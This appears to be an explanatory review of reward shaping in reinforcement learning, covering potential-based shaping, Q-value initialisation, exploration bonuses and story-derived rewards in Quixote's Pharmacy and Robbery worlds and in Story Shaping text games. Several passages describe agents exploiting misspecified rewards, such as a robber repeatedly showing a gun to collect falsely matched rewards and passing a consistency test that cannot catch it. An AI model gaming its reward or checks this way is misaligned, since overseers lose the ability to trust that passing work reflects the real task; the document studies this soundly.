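Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The four flags and the goal divide the journey into five legs, and the formula treats each as equally long. It subtracts half a leg because, on average, the agent is halfway to its next target. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, to −28, −20, −12 and −4. Reaching the goal raises it to zero.

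Ng and colleagues tried this potential and a more finely tuned one. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping with an estimate of the optimal value made the agent learn the series of goals faster.

The task required the flags, so the potential only had to speed up learning. If the designer of Pharmacy World changed the task so that an errand ended only once the agent had medicine it had paid for, the story events would serve the same purpose as the flags, and a story potential could help the agent learn to buy the medicine sooner. But the designer's new ending would be what made buying optimal, and the agent would eventually learn to buy even without the stories.

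### A head start in the Q-values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping with such a potential is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. Q-learning, the method used in Pharmacy World, keeps its estimates of the Q-values in a table. After every step, it compares the estimate for the action just taken with the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the difference. The table's initial values are often zeros.

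Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with its estimate for every action in state s raised by the potential Φ(s). He proved by induction that the same sequence of experiences changes both learners' estimates by the same amounts.

One step of the pharmacy errand shows why. Suppose there is no discounting, the agent has left the house and its potential is now 11, and entering the bank would raise it to 22. The shaped learner's table contains only zeros, so when it enters the bank and receives −1 + 11 = 10, its error is 10. The other learner receives only −1, but it moves from a state valued at 11 in its table to one valued at 22, so its error is −1 + 22 − 11 = 10. If either learner instead steps to a state with the same potential, its error is −1.

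The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Wiewiora showed that the learners then choose actions with identical probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. This is true of the most common rules, such as taking the best-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The equivalence also explains the ending condition, because a finished episode has no future rewards. The second learner therefore gives home a value of zero, and the first matches it only if the potential of home is also zero.

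For Quixote, someone could therefore get the same effect as a story potential by setting the table's starting values before training, without ever giving a story reward. These values make the agent try the events of the story early, because each event leads to a state with a higher starting value. Experience then replaces them. With enough further exploration of both routes, the values reach −8 for theft and −20 for buying, whatever they were at the start. If training stopped early, the agent might still buy, but only because it had not finished learning.

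The same reasoning applies to learning from demonstrations. Forbes and colleagues mention earlier work that turned an expert's demonstrations into a potential, with a guarantee that holds even if the demonstration is suboptimal. A story about a paying customer is a suboptimal demonstration when judged by the task reward in Pharmacy World.

Starting values can greatly affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting values are too low, the time the agent takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, that time grows only polynomially, because whenever an action turns out worse than estimated, the agent moves on to something it has not yet tried.

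A story potential errs on the high side, but by a wide margin. One step from home, a buyer that has completed seven events has a starting value of 77, while the true value is −1. If each arrival home corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the estimate needs 42 arrivals to come within 1 of the truth. Until then, the estimate keeps drawing the agent back to the end of a story that is not the best route. A smaller base value would shorten this phase. A potential closer to the ideal, which here is minus the number of steps remaining, would shorten it further, but it would mostly estimate distance and contain little of the story.

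*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. The paper describes a system that derives its potential from a language model's judgements, but the pilot experiment ran without the shaping reward, so it is unknown whether the system speeds up learning.

### Advice about actions

A potential on states is an awkward way to express a story, because most story events are things that someone does. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the formula to potentials on actions. As Forbes and colleagues set it out, the shaping reward becomes

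F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The shaped Q-value of an action is then its task value minus Φ(s, a), and this difference varies from one action to another. At the pharmacy counter, a potential of 5 on paying would make the learned value of paying 5 lower than it should be. The agent has to add the 5 back whenever it chooses.

This form could express the advice "pay here" directly. At first all the learned values are zero, so the added 5 makes the agent prefer paying. Later the learned value of paying comes to include −5, which cancels the added 5. The designer has to change the agent's rule for choosing actions so that it includes the advice, and keep the advice there for as long as the agent uses those values. Removing it after training would bias the agent against paying.

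In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training. The shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent enters it. Quixote could then start with a plot graph from a few stories and revise it as more came in. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this result to improve its potential throughout training. As Forbes and colleagues note, starting Q-values cannot reproduce the effect of a changing potential, so the designer would have to give the agent the shaping rewards directly. The result covers a bonus that varies over time only if the change is in the potential and the bonus still equals the discounted difference in potentials.

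In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined the two extensions in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* so that an expert could specify any bonus and a program would find the potential. A potential written by hand can fail to reward the advised action. For example, an expert might encourage the same action in two states by giving it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the two potentials cancel and the agent receives no bonus for following the advice.

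Their program learns a second table of values alongside the ordinary Q-values and uses it as the potential. It trains this table on the negative of the expert's bonus, R†. Once the table has settled, its entries on average satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

and moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side has the form of a potential-based reward, and the right side is the bonus the expert asked for. The second table starts at zero. They argued that the agent therefore did not need to add anything back when choosing its actions.

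They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. When they added this bonus directly, the agent got worse over 100 episodes because it found a loop, as in the bicycle example. With the learned potential, the agent improved much faster than one without a bonus. They also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps, with a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning towards. Over the last tenth of training, agents kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 steps with the learned potential, 9,511 with the bonus added directly and 5,115 without a bonus. Each method used the discount factor that suited it best. With a shared factor of 0.8, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115.

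The two promises conflict. If the agent ends up receiving the expert's bonus on average, the bonus should have its usual effect, including any effect on the optimal policy. Harutyunyan and four other researchers later proved that the guarantee fails. As Forbes and colleagues summarise the proof, the guarantee holds for the first action of a trajectory, but later actions may be suboptimal for the task. The potential at the moment of choice shifts the Q-values, and by the time of those later actions the second table is no longer zero. Both experiments used bonuses that pointed towards the task's goal, so neither tested advice that led away from it.

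At the pharmacy counter, an agent with money and a prescription can earn 22 in story reward by paying, which completes two more story events, and none by stealing. The second table, which holds the potential, settles at −22 for paying and 0 for stealing. Since the shaped Q-value is the task value minus the potential, paying gains 22 over stealing, as it does under the original story reward. The conversion would therefore preserve Quixote's reward very well, including its power to override the task. If the agent adds the current potential back before each choice, paying loses its advantage of 22 and the story reward can no longer override the task.

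The same five researchers proposed a method called PIES, which works with any bonus and reduces its weight during training until it reaches zero. In the pharmacy example, the full story reward gives buying an advantage of 77 over theft and the extra steps subtract 12, so buying stays optimal until the weight falls below 12/77, or about 16 per cent, after which theft is optimal. Forbes and colleagues object that the bonus is absent for part of the training, so a designer has to balance its help against its harm. The designer also has to choose how fast the bonus fades. If it fades before the agent has found the pharmacy, it helps very little, and if it fades slowly, the agent spends most of its training on a policy it will have to abandon.

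### Receiving a bonus and losing it later

Researchers often reward an agent for exploring, for example with a bonus in places it has rarely visited or where it predicts poorly what will happen next. Such a bonus, known as intrinsic motivation, depends on the agent's whole history, not just its present state and action. It can also distract the agent from its task. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict kept watching a screen that showed random images.

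Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced PBIM, a method that gives these rewards a potential without having to work out what it is. The agent receives the bonus unchanged until the last step of the episode, when it loses all the bonus it has received. Without discounting, this is the repayment shown in the pharmacy table. With discounting, the deduction for each bonus has to grow with every step between receiving it and the end of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 11 on the first of 20 steps becomes a deduction of 13.3 on the last.

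In the proof, the agent's next action may change the bonuses to come, but the final deduction, once discounted, changes by an equal and opposite amount. The rest of the deduction is for bonuses the agent has already received, which no action can alter. The proof requires one assumption, that the bonuses are "future-agnostic", meaning that the bonus at each step does not depend on actions the agent takes later. This rules out empowerment, a reward for being in states from which the agent's future actions can make a large difference.

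Quixote's story reward satisfies the assumption because it depends only on the events so far. A reward that rose with the agent's chance of finishing the story would violate it, because that chance depends on what the agent does next.

The deduction can make learning harder. If every bonus is positive, the last step of an episode brings a large loss, and the agent may at first learn to avoid ending the episode. In Pharmacy World, the agent that had followed the story most faithfully would lose the most by going home. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that bonuses and deductions both average zero.

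Forbes and colleagues then generalised the method so that deductions can come before the end of the episode. In Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a designer chooses when the agent loses each bonus. The agent must lose the full amount exactly once, increased to offset discounting, and never before it has received the bonus. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies can take this form. In their experiments, the agent lost each bonus 1 or 10 steps after receiving it, or on the last step if the episode ended sooner.

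They tried the methods in DoorKey, an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The exploration bonus was a constant α divided by the number of times the agent had visited its current position in that episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key.

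This bonus rewards the agent for waiting. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent loses at most 0.005 of its reward for the goal by waiting one step. It earns 0.0125 for spending a second step on the same square, and waiting keeps gaining it more than it loses until it has spent four steps there. The table shows the results in this setting, where the bonus interfered with the task most. The GRM rows give the normalised versions.

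| Reward | Training steps before convergence | Mean episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Bonus added directly | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM without normalisation | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM with normalisation | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, deduction after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, deduction after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

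The agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal but took about 24 steps longer than the agents with GRM. PBIM without normalisation failed as completely as training with no bonus, although in theory its optimal policy was the right one. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the ten-step delay succeeded as a compromise, because the agent soon learns to ignore a bonus that is deducted immediately and takes a long time to connect a deduction at the end with the behaviour that caused it. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus rarely made waiting worthwhile, and all the methods ended within two steps of one another, at about 36 to 37 steps per episode.

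Their other main test, Cliff Walking, needs no exploration bonus. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal and loses 100 points if it steps off. The shortest safe route takes 13 moves, and an agent without a bonus found it in about 500 episodes. With a bonus for states that were hard to predict, the agent needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. In a final test of ten agents per method, those without a bonus and those with a one-step deduction always took the shortest route. Agents trained with the other methods took longer on average, including those trained with versions of PBIM and GRM that preserve the optimal policy in theory.

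PBIM and GRM add little to a story reward like Quixote's. The tree already records which rewards the agent has received, so the potential of each node is known. Adjusting for discounting at each step keeps the amount still to be deducted equal to the current node's potential. If the adjustment is left until the end, the deduction also depends on when each event happened, which the node does not record. The deduction can also become very large. In a 640-step episode at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step would lead to a final deduction of about 615. PBIM and GRM would be more useful for a story reward without a tree, such as a language model's score for everything the agent had done so far. Bahrpeyma notes that GRM works only for tasks that end.

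### Removing only part of the reward

Every conversion that uses a potential to guarantee the same optimal policy leaves theft's lead over buying at 12. The story reward could reduce that lead to 1 and theft would still be optimal.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), a method from 2025, adds a correction to the bonus during training rather than restricting the bonus's form, according to Bahrpeyma. For the pharmacy errand, the correction would have to cut the story's preference for buying from 77 to less than 12. The remainder could still make the agent favour buying over slower or clumsier alternatives to theft, which a potential cannot do.

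The right amount to remove depends on how far apart the routes are under the task reward, and during training the program has only estimates of their values. If it overestimates theft's lead, it leaves too much of the story reward in place, and buying becomes optimal. The closer the two routes are, the less room there is for error. When they tie, preserving the whole set of optimal policies requires removing all of the advantage that the story reward gives to buying, even though buying would earn as much task reward as theft.

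## Robbery World: rewards for matching events to actions by word similarity

In Pharmacy World, people drew the plot graph and matched its events to the grid by hand. Harrison and Riedl automated both steps in their other 2016 study. They took 60 crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery from the work behind *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* and had Quixote match events to actions by comparing their wording. Closer matches earn larger rewards, so two ways of completing the same event can earn different amounts, which did not happen in Pharmacy World.

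### One policy for robber, teller and police

Robbery World consists of the inside and the outside of a bank. John the robber starts outside, Sally the teller starts inside, and the police have to arrive from elsewhere. The objects are a cash register, a bag, a note, a gun, a revolver and the money. The characters can move, give and take objects, draw or show a weapon, shoot each other, open the register and stash the money. Sally can also press the alarm or call the police, and the police can make an arrest. There are 97 actions, and only one happens at a time. An episode ends when John leaves with the money, when the police arrest him or when he dies.

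A single policy chooses every character's actions. Harrison and Riedl saw a use for this in games, where a person could play one character while the policy directed the others. Having one policy also means there is only one return to maximise, so the robber and the police do not have rewards of their own.

Harrison and Riedl first trained the agent without stories. When they rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it only if John left with the money, he entered the bank, opened the register, took the money and walked out without dealing with Sally or the police. Neither policy resembles the stories, in which John always interacts with Sally, the police or both.

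### Comparing sentences with action labels

Scheherazade's cleaning method turned the 60 stories into about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only in the order of events. Each action in Robbery World has a short English label. Quixote matches these labels to events by comparing them with the workers' sentences, such as "John showed Sally his gun."

It starts from word2vec, a program that represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Quixote adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence to get a vector for the whole sentence, and does the same for each action label. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between an event E and an action A is the average cosine over the event's n sentences:

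sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A),

where e stands for each sentence in turn. An action matches an event if their similarity is above a chosen threshold. Several actions can match one event, and one action can match several events. If an event matches no action at all, Quixote deletes it from every plot.

Quixote then builds the trajectory tree from the remaining events. An action that completes the next event on a branch earns 2 times its similarity to that event, and every other action earns −1. A perfect match therefore earns 2, and a match with similarity 0.6 earns 1.2. Harrison and Riedl chose these values because they gave acceptable results in practice.

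Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "Sally gives John money" and "John gives Sally money" have identical vectors and a cosine of exactly 1, though the money goes in opposite directions. Averaging the similarities penalises events that people describe in different ways. If four sentences have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to the right action, the average is 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 rejects a correct match. An event's reward in Robbery World depends on how workers phrased the event and how a programmer labelled the action, whereas in Pharmacy World it depended on how many stories contained the event.

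### Four sets of matches

Harrison and Riedl trained the agent with matches picked by hand, and then with automatic matches at three thresholds. They used the same learning method as in Pharmacy World, but with 500,000 training episodes and a discount factor of 0.9.

A policy counted as consistent if its actions completed the events of one of the plots used for training. Both policies learned without stories failed this test, and all four learned with stories passed.

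| Matches | Plots | Nodes in the tree | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by hand | Not reported | Not reported | Follows a plot from the stories |
| Threshold 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Follows a plot, but the police play no part |
| Threshold 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same as with matches picked by hand |
| Threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John's showing the gun completes many different events |

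The number of plots falls so steeply because plots that differ only in a deleted event become identical. This makes the tree much smaller and the agent's problem easier.

At 0.7, Quixote found no match for Sally taking the money from the register or for the police arriving. The agent learned both actions anyway, despite a penalty of 1 for each, because they made later rewards possible. Sally has to take the money before she can hand it over, and presumably the police have to arrive before they can arrest John. At 0.8, none of the police's actions matched the events that involved them, so the agent had no later reward to gain by bringing the police to the bank.

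### Why John keeps showing the gun

The problem at 0.6 was that some events were matched to actions when they should have had no match. Harrison and Riedl give the example of "John sees Sally", for which Robbery World has no reasonable action. Robbery stories contain many such events. In Li and colleagues' plot graph of a bank robbery, John waits in line and demands money, and Sally screams and is scared, but Robbery World offers none of these kinds of action. The graph also has separate events for pulling out the gun, pointing it at Sally and showing it, which are easy to confuse when matching by word similarity.

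A simplified calculation shows how seeing Sally can turn into showing her a gun. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and that different words are at right angles, except that "sees" and "shows" have a cosine of 0.3. "John sees Sally" has three words, and "John shows Sally gun" has four. The cosine between the two sentences is

(1 + 1 + 0.3) / (√3 × √4) ≈ 0.66.

The names contribute most of this similarity. The cosine would be 0.58 even if "sees" and "shows" had nothing in common. At a threshold of 0.7, Quixote would reject the match and delete the event, but at 0.6 it accepts the match, and John earns a reward of 1.33 for showing Sally the gun because Quixote treats that action as seeing her.

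The agent can still earn rewards by repeating an action in some cases, although the trajectory tree is supposed to prevent this. If showing the gun also matches the next event, John can show it again and earn another reward. He cannot continue forever, as the bicycle that rode in circles could, because the plot has a limited number of events.

Until then, showing the gun once more earns a reward of at least 1.2 but delays the rest of the plot by one step, which reduces the rest's value by a tenth. Repetition therefore raises the total whenever the rest is worth less than 12. Eight perfectly matched events in a row, with no unrewarded steps between them, are worth only about 11.4. An event that needs two steps of preparation adds −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = −0.28 even if the match is perfect. Where the tree offers a choice, the agent therefore has a reason to take the branch on which it can keep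 showing the gun.

### What the consistency test leaves out

The policy at 0.6 passed the consistency test because the test relies on the same matches as the reward. The matches determine both which events remain in the plots and which events the agent's actions complete. The test compares these, so it can't detect a false match that affects both. If every event matched opening the register, an agent could open the register repeatedly until it reached the end of a plot, and its policy would be consistent.

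The tree makes the test even easier to pass. The agent can only move down a branch, so the events it has completed always form the beginning of some plot, and it only has to reach the end of one. Passing therefore shows only that the reward was large enough to make the agent follow the tree, which the two policies learned without stories did not do. The tree may still not describe what happens in the bank.

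The test also doesn't detect missing matches. At 0.8, a robbery in which the police play no part counts as consistent because Quixote has also removed the police from the plots.

Harrison and Riedl found the problem at 0.6 by looking at the actions, which they wrote that most people would probably consider unnatural. They could have used a stricter test, because they had already picked a set of matches by hand and had assumed perfect matches when they judged the policy in which the police arrest John at once. By those matches, showing Sally the gun again would not complete the event of seeing her, or most of the other events, so the policy would probably have failed.

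### False matches and missed matches in later systems

Robbery World suggests that false matches do more harm than missed ones, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of policies in one small world. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They studied agents that receive rewards from vision-language models, which score how well an image or video fits a sentence, often by the cosine between two vectors. To separate the two kinds of error, they built one reward that missed some subgoals in the instructions and another that rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in places where the agent had achieved nothing. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missed subgoals did.

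The real models made many such errors. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs when they were supposed to fetch a key. In a navigation task called Minigrid, adding one model's reward lowered the agent's score from 24.9 to 12.4. The models also gave high scores to behaviour that contradicted an instruction containing "not" or that carried out an instruction's steps in the wrong order. Quixote avoids ordering errors because the tree fixes which event can come next, but its sums of word vectors provide no better way to handle "not".

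Huang and colleagues reduced the damage by giving each reward only once, and only above a high threshold set using correct examples. With the same model, this raised the Minigrid score to 31.2 but slightly lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge. They then subtracted from each reward the share of recent steps on which the agent had seemed to fulfil the instruction, which raised the Minigrid score to 37.5. Quixote already rewards each event only once, but has no similar subtraction. If John spent half his recent steps showing the gun, and each of those actions matched "John sees Sally", the subtraction would reduce a reward of 1 for that event to 0.5.

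Designers of robot-training systems still face the same choice of threshold. *VLAW* (2026) describes a vision-language model that answered "yes" too readily when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives among 40 human-labelled attempts. *MARVL* (2026) tested a widely used model on images and instructions from five robot tasks, including opening a door and opening a drawer. The model often failed to score an image clearly higher with its own instruction than with the others. In Robbery World, however, the 0.8 threshold also removed the police from the story.

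### Two rewards for the same event

As in Pharmacy World, the published reward replaces a task reward, so a separate task reward is needed for the comparison. Based on the second policy learned without stories, a suitable task is to get John out of the bank with the money. The task reward is again −1 for every step until he is out.

This example uses invented similarities. John is inside the bank with a gun and a revolver, and the tree contains one plot with three events: John shows his gun, Sally gives John the money, and John leaves. Each event has a similarity of 0.9 to the obvious action, so completing it earns 1.8. Opening the register and taking the money out of it match no event.

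| Step | Reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| John shows Sally the gun | 1.8 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Sally opens the register | −1 | 0.9 | −0.90 |
| Sally takes the money | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Sally gives John the money | 1.8 | 0.729 | 1.31 |
| John leaves | 1.8 | 0.656 | 1.18 |

The robbery's return under the story reward is about 2.58. If John instead opens the register, takes the money and leaves, he completes no events, because leaving comes last in the plot and he has skipped the first two. His return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. Under the task reward, this quiet theft also has a return of −2.71, but the robbery takes two more steps and has a return of −4.10. The story reward therefore makes the robbery optimal even though the task reward ranks it below the theft, which is an overriding change. Lower similarities would not have prevented this, because the robbery beats the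 theft if each event earns more than −0.42, and even at the lowest threshold a matched event earns at least 1.2.

Suppose showing the revolver also matches the first event, with a similarity of 0.75. This action earns 1.5 instead of 1.8, so the return from the robbery falls to 2.28 and John prefers the gun. The task reward gives no reason for this preference. If Sally opened the register only for an armed robber, both weapons would be optimal for the task and the story reward would break the tie between them. A programmer could reverse John's choice by rewording the two labels.

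This difference means that no potential on states can produce the story reward. With a task reward of −1 per step, the shaping reward is 2.8 for showing the gun and 2.5 for showing the revolver. If showing a weapon changes nothing except the node in the tree, both actions lead from the same state s to the same state s′. A potential Φ would then give both actions the same shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so it can't produce both values.

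Without discounting, a designer could avoid this problem by splitting the node in two, so that the tree records which weapon John showed. Every path to a given node would then collect the same total reward, as in Pharmacy World, and the story reward would again come from a potential that differs between endings. Bahrpeyma similarly treats a potential that depends on the current step of a plan as fixed shaping over an enlarged set of states.

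With γ = 0.9, splitting the nodes is not enough to make the shaping reward potential-based. Suppose John can hand Sally the note and take it back, and neither action advances the plot. Both actions earn −1 under both the published reward and the task reward, so the shaping reward for each is zero. For a potential to produce these zeros, its values before and after John hands over the note would each have to be 0.9 times the other, so both would have to be zero. John can hand over the note and take it back both before and after he shows the gun, so the potential would be zero in both states. The shaping reward for showing the gun would then also have to be zero, but it is 2.8.

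The potentials on actions that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced would not guarantee that the reward preserves the optimal policy either. The agent has to take those potentials into account when it chooses its actions, but Quixote only adds the similarity to the agent's reward.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that a reward without a potential can still preserve the optimal policies, provided that every action optimal for the task remains optimal and every other action remains worse. The three-event example meets neither condition, because John's best first action for the task is to open the register, but with the story reward it is to show the gun.

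### A robbery as people usually tell it

With good matches, the story reward worked as Harrison and Riedl intended, and John robbed the bank roughly as people describe it. Without the stories, he emptied the register and left without confronting anyone. With them, he had to deal with other people, which a robber in Li and colleagues' plot graph does by pulling out a gun or handing over a note that demands money.

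In Pharmacy World, a reward of the same kind led the agent to buy instead of steal. The reward in Robbery World led the agent to replace a quiet theft with a robbery, which most people would consider worse. In both cases, the agent switched from the quickest behaviour to the one people usually describe in stories. The change in Pharmacy World looks like a moral improvement because customers in stories about pharmacies usually pay.

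The workers had described what they thought would typically happen in a bank robbery. *Choose Your Own Sociocultural Training Adventure* (2013), an article by DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded Riedl's work on Scheherazade, explains that the system can handle any topic if people generally agree on its main events. People can agree on how a robbery usually goes and still think nobody should commit one.

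In a game, a robber who behaves like a robber is a success. Harrison and Riedl wanted to let people without programming skills create virtual characters, including enemies. Their paper describes the stories as defining a space of "believable" behaviours in one place and of "acceptable" behaviour in another. The same behaviour can be both on a trip to the pharmacy, but believable behaviour in a bank robbery is a crime. Eight months earlier, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* had presented Quixote as a way for robots to learn acceptable sequences of events, but the reward is built in the same way for both purposes.

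The stories do contain signs of disapproval. In Harrison and Riedl's example story, the police catch John and he is convicted. But Quixote rewards an arrest like any other event, with up to 2 for completing it. Robbery World has no action for a conviction, so a correct set of matches would remove the conviction from the plots. Since one policy controls every character, the rewards for robbing Sally and arresting John add to the same return. If the policy controlled only John and still received both rewards, it would be rewarded for getting him arrested.

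DARPA also imagined soldiers learning from stories about common mistakes in dealing with people from another culture. A soldier would understand such a story as a warning, but Quixote would reward an agent for each event in it, including the mistake.

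## Story Shaping: a story bonus added to the score of a text game

Neither of Quixote's experiments had a separate reward for the task, so judging the effect of the stories required supplying one. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) separates the task reward from the story reward. Its agents play text games, in which the player reads a description of a place and types a short command such as "go east". The game gives a score for winning, and *Story Shaping* adds a bonus to that score when the agent makes its world resemble a story.

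### One story as a set of facts

Story Shaping needs only one story, whereas Quixote needs dozens to build a plot graph. In the game 9:05, a man wakes up to a phone call telling him to go to work. The story used for this game is a single sentence in which the narrator eats a Pop-Tart, takes a shower and starts work.

A language program finds each verb in the story, who did the action and to what, and writes these as triples of subject, relation and object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, DRINK, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). A set of such triples is called a knowledge graph. The triple (you, DRINK, coffee) records that the action happened and stands in for any effects of drinking coffee that the program cannot work out.

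The agent builds a second knowledge graph as it plays. After each command, a question-answering model uses the game's text to answer questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?". The answers become triples in the graph. When the agent adds a triple that is also in the story's graph, it earns the bonus.

Peng and colleagues deliberately left the order of events out of the story's graph, so the agent has to learn by trial and error which events must come first. On the pharmacy errand, this would help the thief, who would earn bonuses for arriving at the pharmacy and for going home. Quixote did not reward those events because the thief had skipped the bank. The buyer's lead over the thief would shrink from seven rewarded events to five.

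### The two bonuses

The reward on each step is

r′ = r + α × rₛ + β × rₑ,

where r is the game score, rₛ is the story bonus, rₑ is a bonus for exploring, and α and β are weights. The story bonus is n × ρ, where n is the number of new triples that match the story and ρ is a positive constant. Peng and colleagues do not report the values of α, β or ρ. Since α and ρ only ever appear multiplied together, b can stand for their product, the bonus for one matching triple.

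Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020), in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, built an agent called Q*BERT for the same kind of game, and then an extended version that also earns a bonus for exploring. Peng and colleagues took their exploration bonus from the extended version. The formula is

rₑ = Δ(G_global − G_t), with G_global = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ G_(t−1),

where G_t is the agent's graph at step t and G_global contains every triple the agent has ever had. Read literally, the difference counts triples that the agent once had and has since lost. But Ammanabrolu and colleagues explain it as a reward for new information, which they designed so that the agent could not earn reward by going round in loops. Finding the same room again in a later game earns nothing.

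On that reading, the agent gets the exploration bonus for each triple only once in all of training. The bonus fades as the agent learns the game and has no lasting effect on which policy is optimal. The story bonus can have a lasting effect because the agent can collect it again in every game.

### Three everyday errands

Peng and colleagues trained Q*BERT with and without a story on 9:05 and two other games. In Shopping, the player has to buy clothes, and in See Doctor, the player has a cold and has to get medicine. In all three games, a win during training earns 5 points and nothing else scores. They then ran each agent with 20 random seeds, in games that stopped after 50 steps.

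For these tests, Story Shaping added a commonsense score, which the agents did not receive in training. It gives 2 points for each of these optional acts: eating the Pop-Tart and showering in 9:05; using a coupon and trying on the clothes in Shopping; and drinking hot water, showering, seeing the doctor and getting a prescription in See Doctor.

| Game | Agent | Win rate | Average steps | Commonsense score | Game score |
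|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | With story | 100% | 16.30 | 3.90 of 4 | 5.00 |
| 9:05 | Without | 100% | 7.25 | 0.40 of 4 | 5.00 |
| Shopping | With story | 100% | 12.35 | 3.70 of 4 | 5.00 |
| Shopping | Without | 100% | 6.30 | 0.90 of 4 | 5.00 |
| See Doctor | With story | 95% | 19.15 | 6.70 of 8 | 4.75 |
| See Doctor | Without | 95% | 14.30 | 0.70 of 8 | 4.75 |

The commonsense score is a weak test of common sense because it counts the acts that the stories mention. A high score means that the agent learned to collect the bonus. In See Doctor, drinking hot water and taking a shower are worth 2 points each because the narrator of the story does both, although neither helps.

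Human readers gave a more independent judgement. Thirty people, mostly unfamiliar with text games, read pairs of transcripts, one from each agent, and chose the one that showed more common sense. In 9:05, 64 per cent chose the agent with the story and 9 per cent the agent without it. In Shopping, the figures were 67 and 8 per cent, and both differences were statistically significant. In See Doctor, the figures were 54 and 23 per cent, and the difference was not significant. The percentages match 7 of 11, 8 of 12 and 7 of 13 answers, so one or two readers could have changed any of them considerably.

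The readers also chose the transcript whose actions they understood better, given the goal. They chose the agent with the story less often in 9:05 (36 to 45 per cent) and more often in Shopping (42 to 33 per cent) and See Doctor (46 to 38 per cent), but none of these differences was significant. Some readers who preferred the agent without a story said its shorter route was easier to follow.

### Why equal scores leave the question open

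Peng and colleagues conclude that the stories changed the agents' behaviour without compromising the task. The win rates support this if the task is only to win. The game scores add no further evidence, because a win is worth 5 whether the man in the game goes straight to work or showers first, and a score of 4.75 is just 95 per cent of that.

If matched triples only accumulate during a game, the story bonus has a potential equal to b times the number of triples matched so far. Without discounting, the bonus on each step is exactly the rise in that potential. Quixote needed a tree to make its potential well defined, but Story Shaping doesn't, because the number of matched triples doesn't depend on the order in which the agent matched them. As in Pharmacy World, the agent keeps the bonus when the game ends, so a longer route can finish with a higher potential.

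For example, two routes to work in the game 9:05 might take 7 and 16 steps, close to the averages in the table. The longer route matches two triples, say by eating on step 4 and showering on step 9.

| Setting | Short route | Long route, score only | Long route with bonus | Bonus that makes the long route optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no step cost | 5 | 5 | 5 + 2b | Any b above 0 |
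| γ = 0.9, no step cost | 2.66 | 1.03 | 1.03 + 1.16b | b above 1.40 |
| No discounting, cost of 0.1 per step | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 + 2b | b above 0.45 |

In the first row the story bonus breaks a tie, and in the other two a large enough bonus outweighs the task reward. The average game score would be 5.00 in all three rows.

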